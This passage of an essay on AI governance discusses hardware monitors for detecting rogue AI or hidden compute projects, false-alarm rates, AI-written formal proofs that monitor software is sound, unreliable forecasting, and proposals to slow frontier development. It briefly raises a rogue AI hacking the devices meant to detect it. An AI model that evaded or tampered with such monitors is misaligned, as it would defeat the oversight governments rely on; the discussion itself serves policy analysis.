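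Tools for monitoring hardware are the most direct example. Their difficulty depends on what they have to recognise. In the discussion of the immune system, one participant argued that anything able to detect a rogue AI must take in complicated data and receive frequent updates, so a clever enough AI could hack it. An engineer replied that people already know how to make devices that are extremely hard to hack, provided the devices do one fixed job, run no outside code and have very few inputs. Both can be right, because a sealed device that reports how much work a chip has done could meet those conditions, while a program that judges what the work was for could not.

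Errors are also more serious in a system that fires pulse devices without human review. If it examined a million computing jobs a day and raised a false alarm for one in ten thousand, it would wrongly shut down 100 data centres or laboratories every day. Inspectors could investigate that many alarms before anything was shut down.

Chip counts would have to be very accurate, because the covert project in the *AI 2040* scenario has only about 0.25% of the world's AI computing power. Inspectors who could account for 99% of the world's chips might still miss a project four times that size. Inspecting factories and tracking each new chip from there would help, but many existing chips have no such records.

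AI can help most clearly by securing the monitoring devices. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to put OpenAI's 166-page proof into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI did it with AI in 17 hours. Many copies of the AI may have been working at once, so the comparison somewhat overstates its speed, but the saving is still enormous. The post points out that the same methods can show that a set of security policies is consistent. Engineers could use them to prove that a monitor's software reports what its sensors record and accepts no other instructions.

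Governments that distrust each other could use such a proof no matter whose AI wrote it, because each could check it with its own program. Strangers with different checkers confirmed Alpöge's proof in the same way. An AI of doubtful alignment could therefore do useful work for a treaty, which no other candidate for a pivotal act allows so easily. But the proof would cover only the software. Someone would still have to confirm that the chip behaves as its design specifies and that nobody has opened the box.

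Forecasting is a weaker tool. A treaty could, for instance, set limits that take effect when forecasters expect a dangerous ability within a year, but forecasters have recently missed large changes. Mowshowitz reports that just before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035, and in July they had expected it in the 2040s. When someone asked Claude how likely a proof was within 40 days, it gave a probability of 0.05% and described anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. Within about a week of the proof, the market price on a solution to the P versus NP problem before 2028 had risen from 5% to over 50%, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction. Limits based on what an AI has already done in tests would be less exposed to such errors but would give less warning.

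The calls in 2026 to slow frontier development fit Critch's account better than MIRI's in one respect. Companies developed surprising abilities before anyone had an AI fit for a pivotal act, and Amodei, who heads a leading company, then proposed waiting between models. The AI Futures Project recommended an agreement between the United States and China. In 2021 Yudkowsky treated any measure strong enough to work as politically unacceptable, but some proposals that would have seemed extreme then are now within the range of acceptable politics.

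But a proposal doesn't show that governments would stop anyone, which is what the critics questioned. The delays that Amodei proposed and Anthropic is trying would gain months at most. Lifland thinks safety requires a much longer slowdown. That slowdown would have to bind China as well, so it would need monitoring that both the US and China trusted, built and installed before the first dangerous AI was ready.

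The plan for a single group to act alone has not become more realistic since then. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in early September, and by 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had a stronger one. Mathematics is only a rough guide to the rest of AI. But if a rival can overtake the leader in about ten weeks, a group planning any decisive task would have less time than even Yudkowsky's shortest lead would give it.
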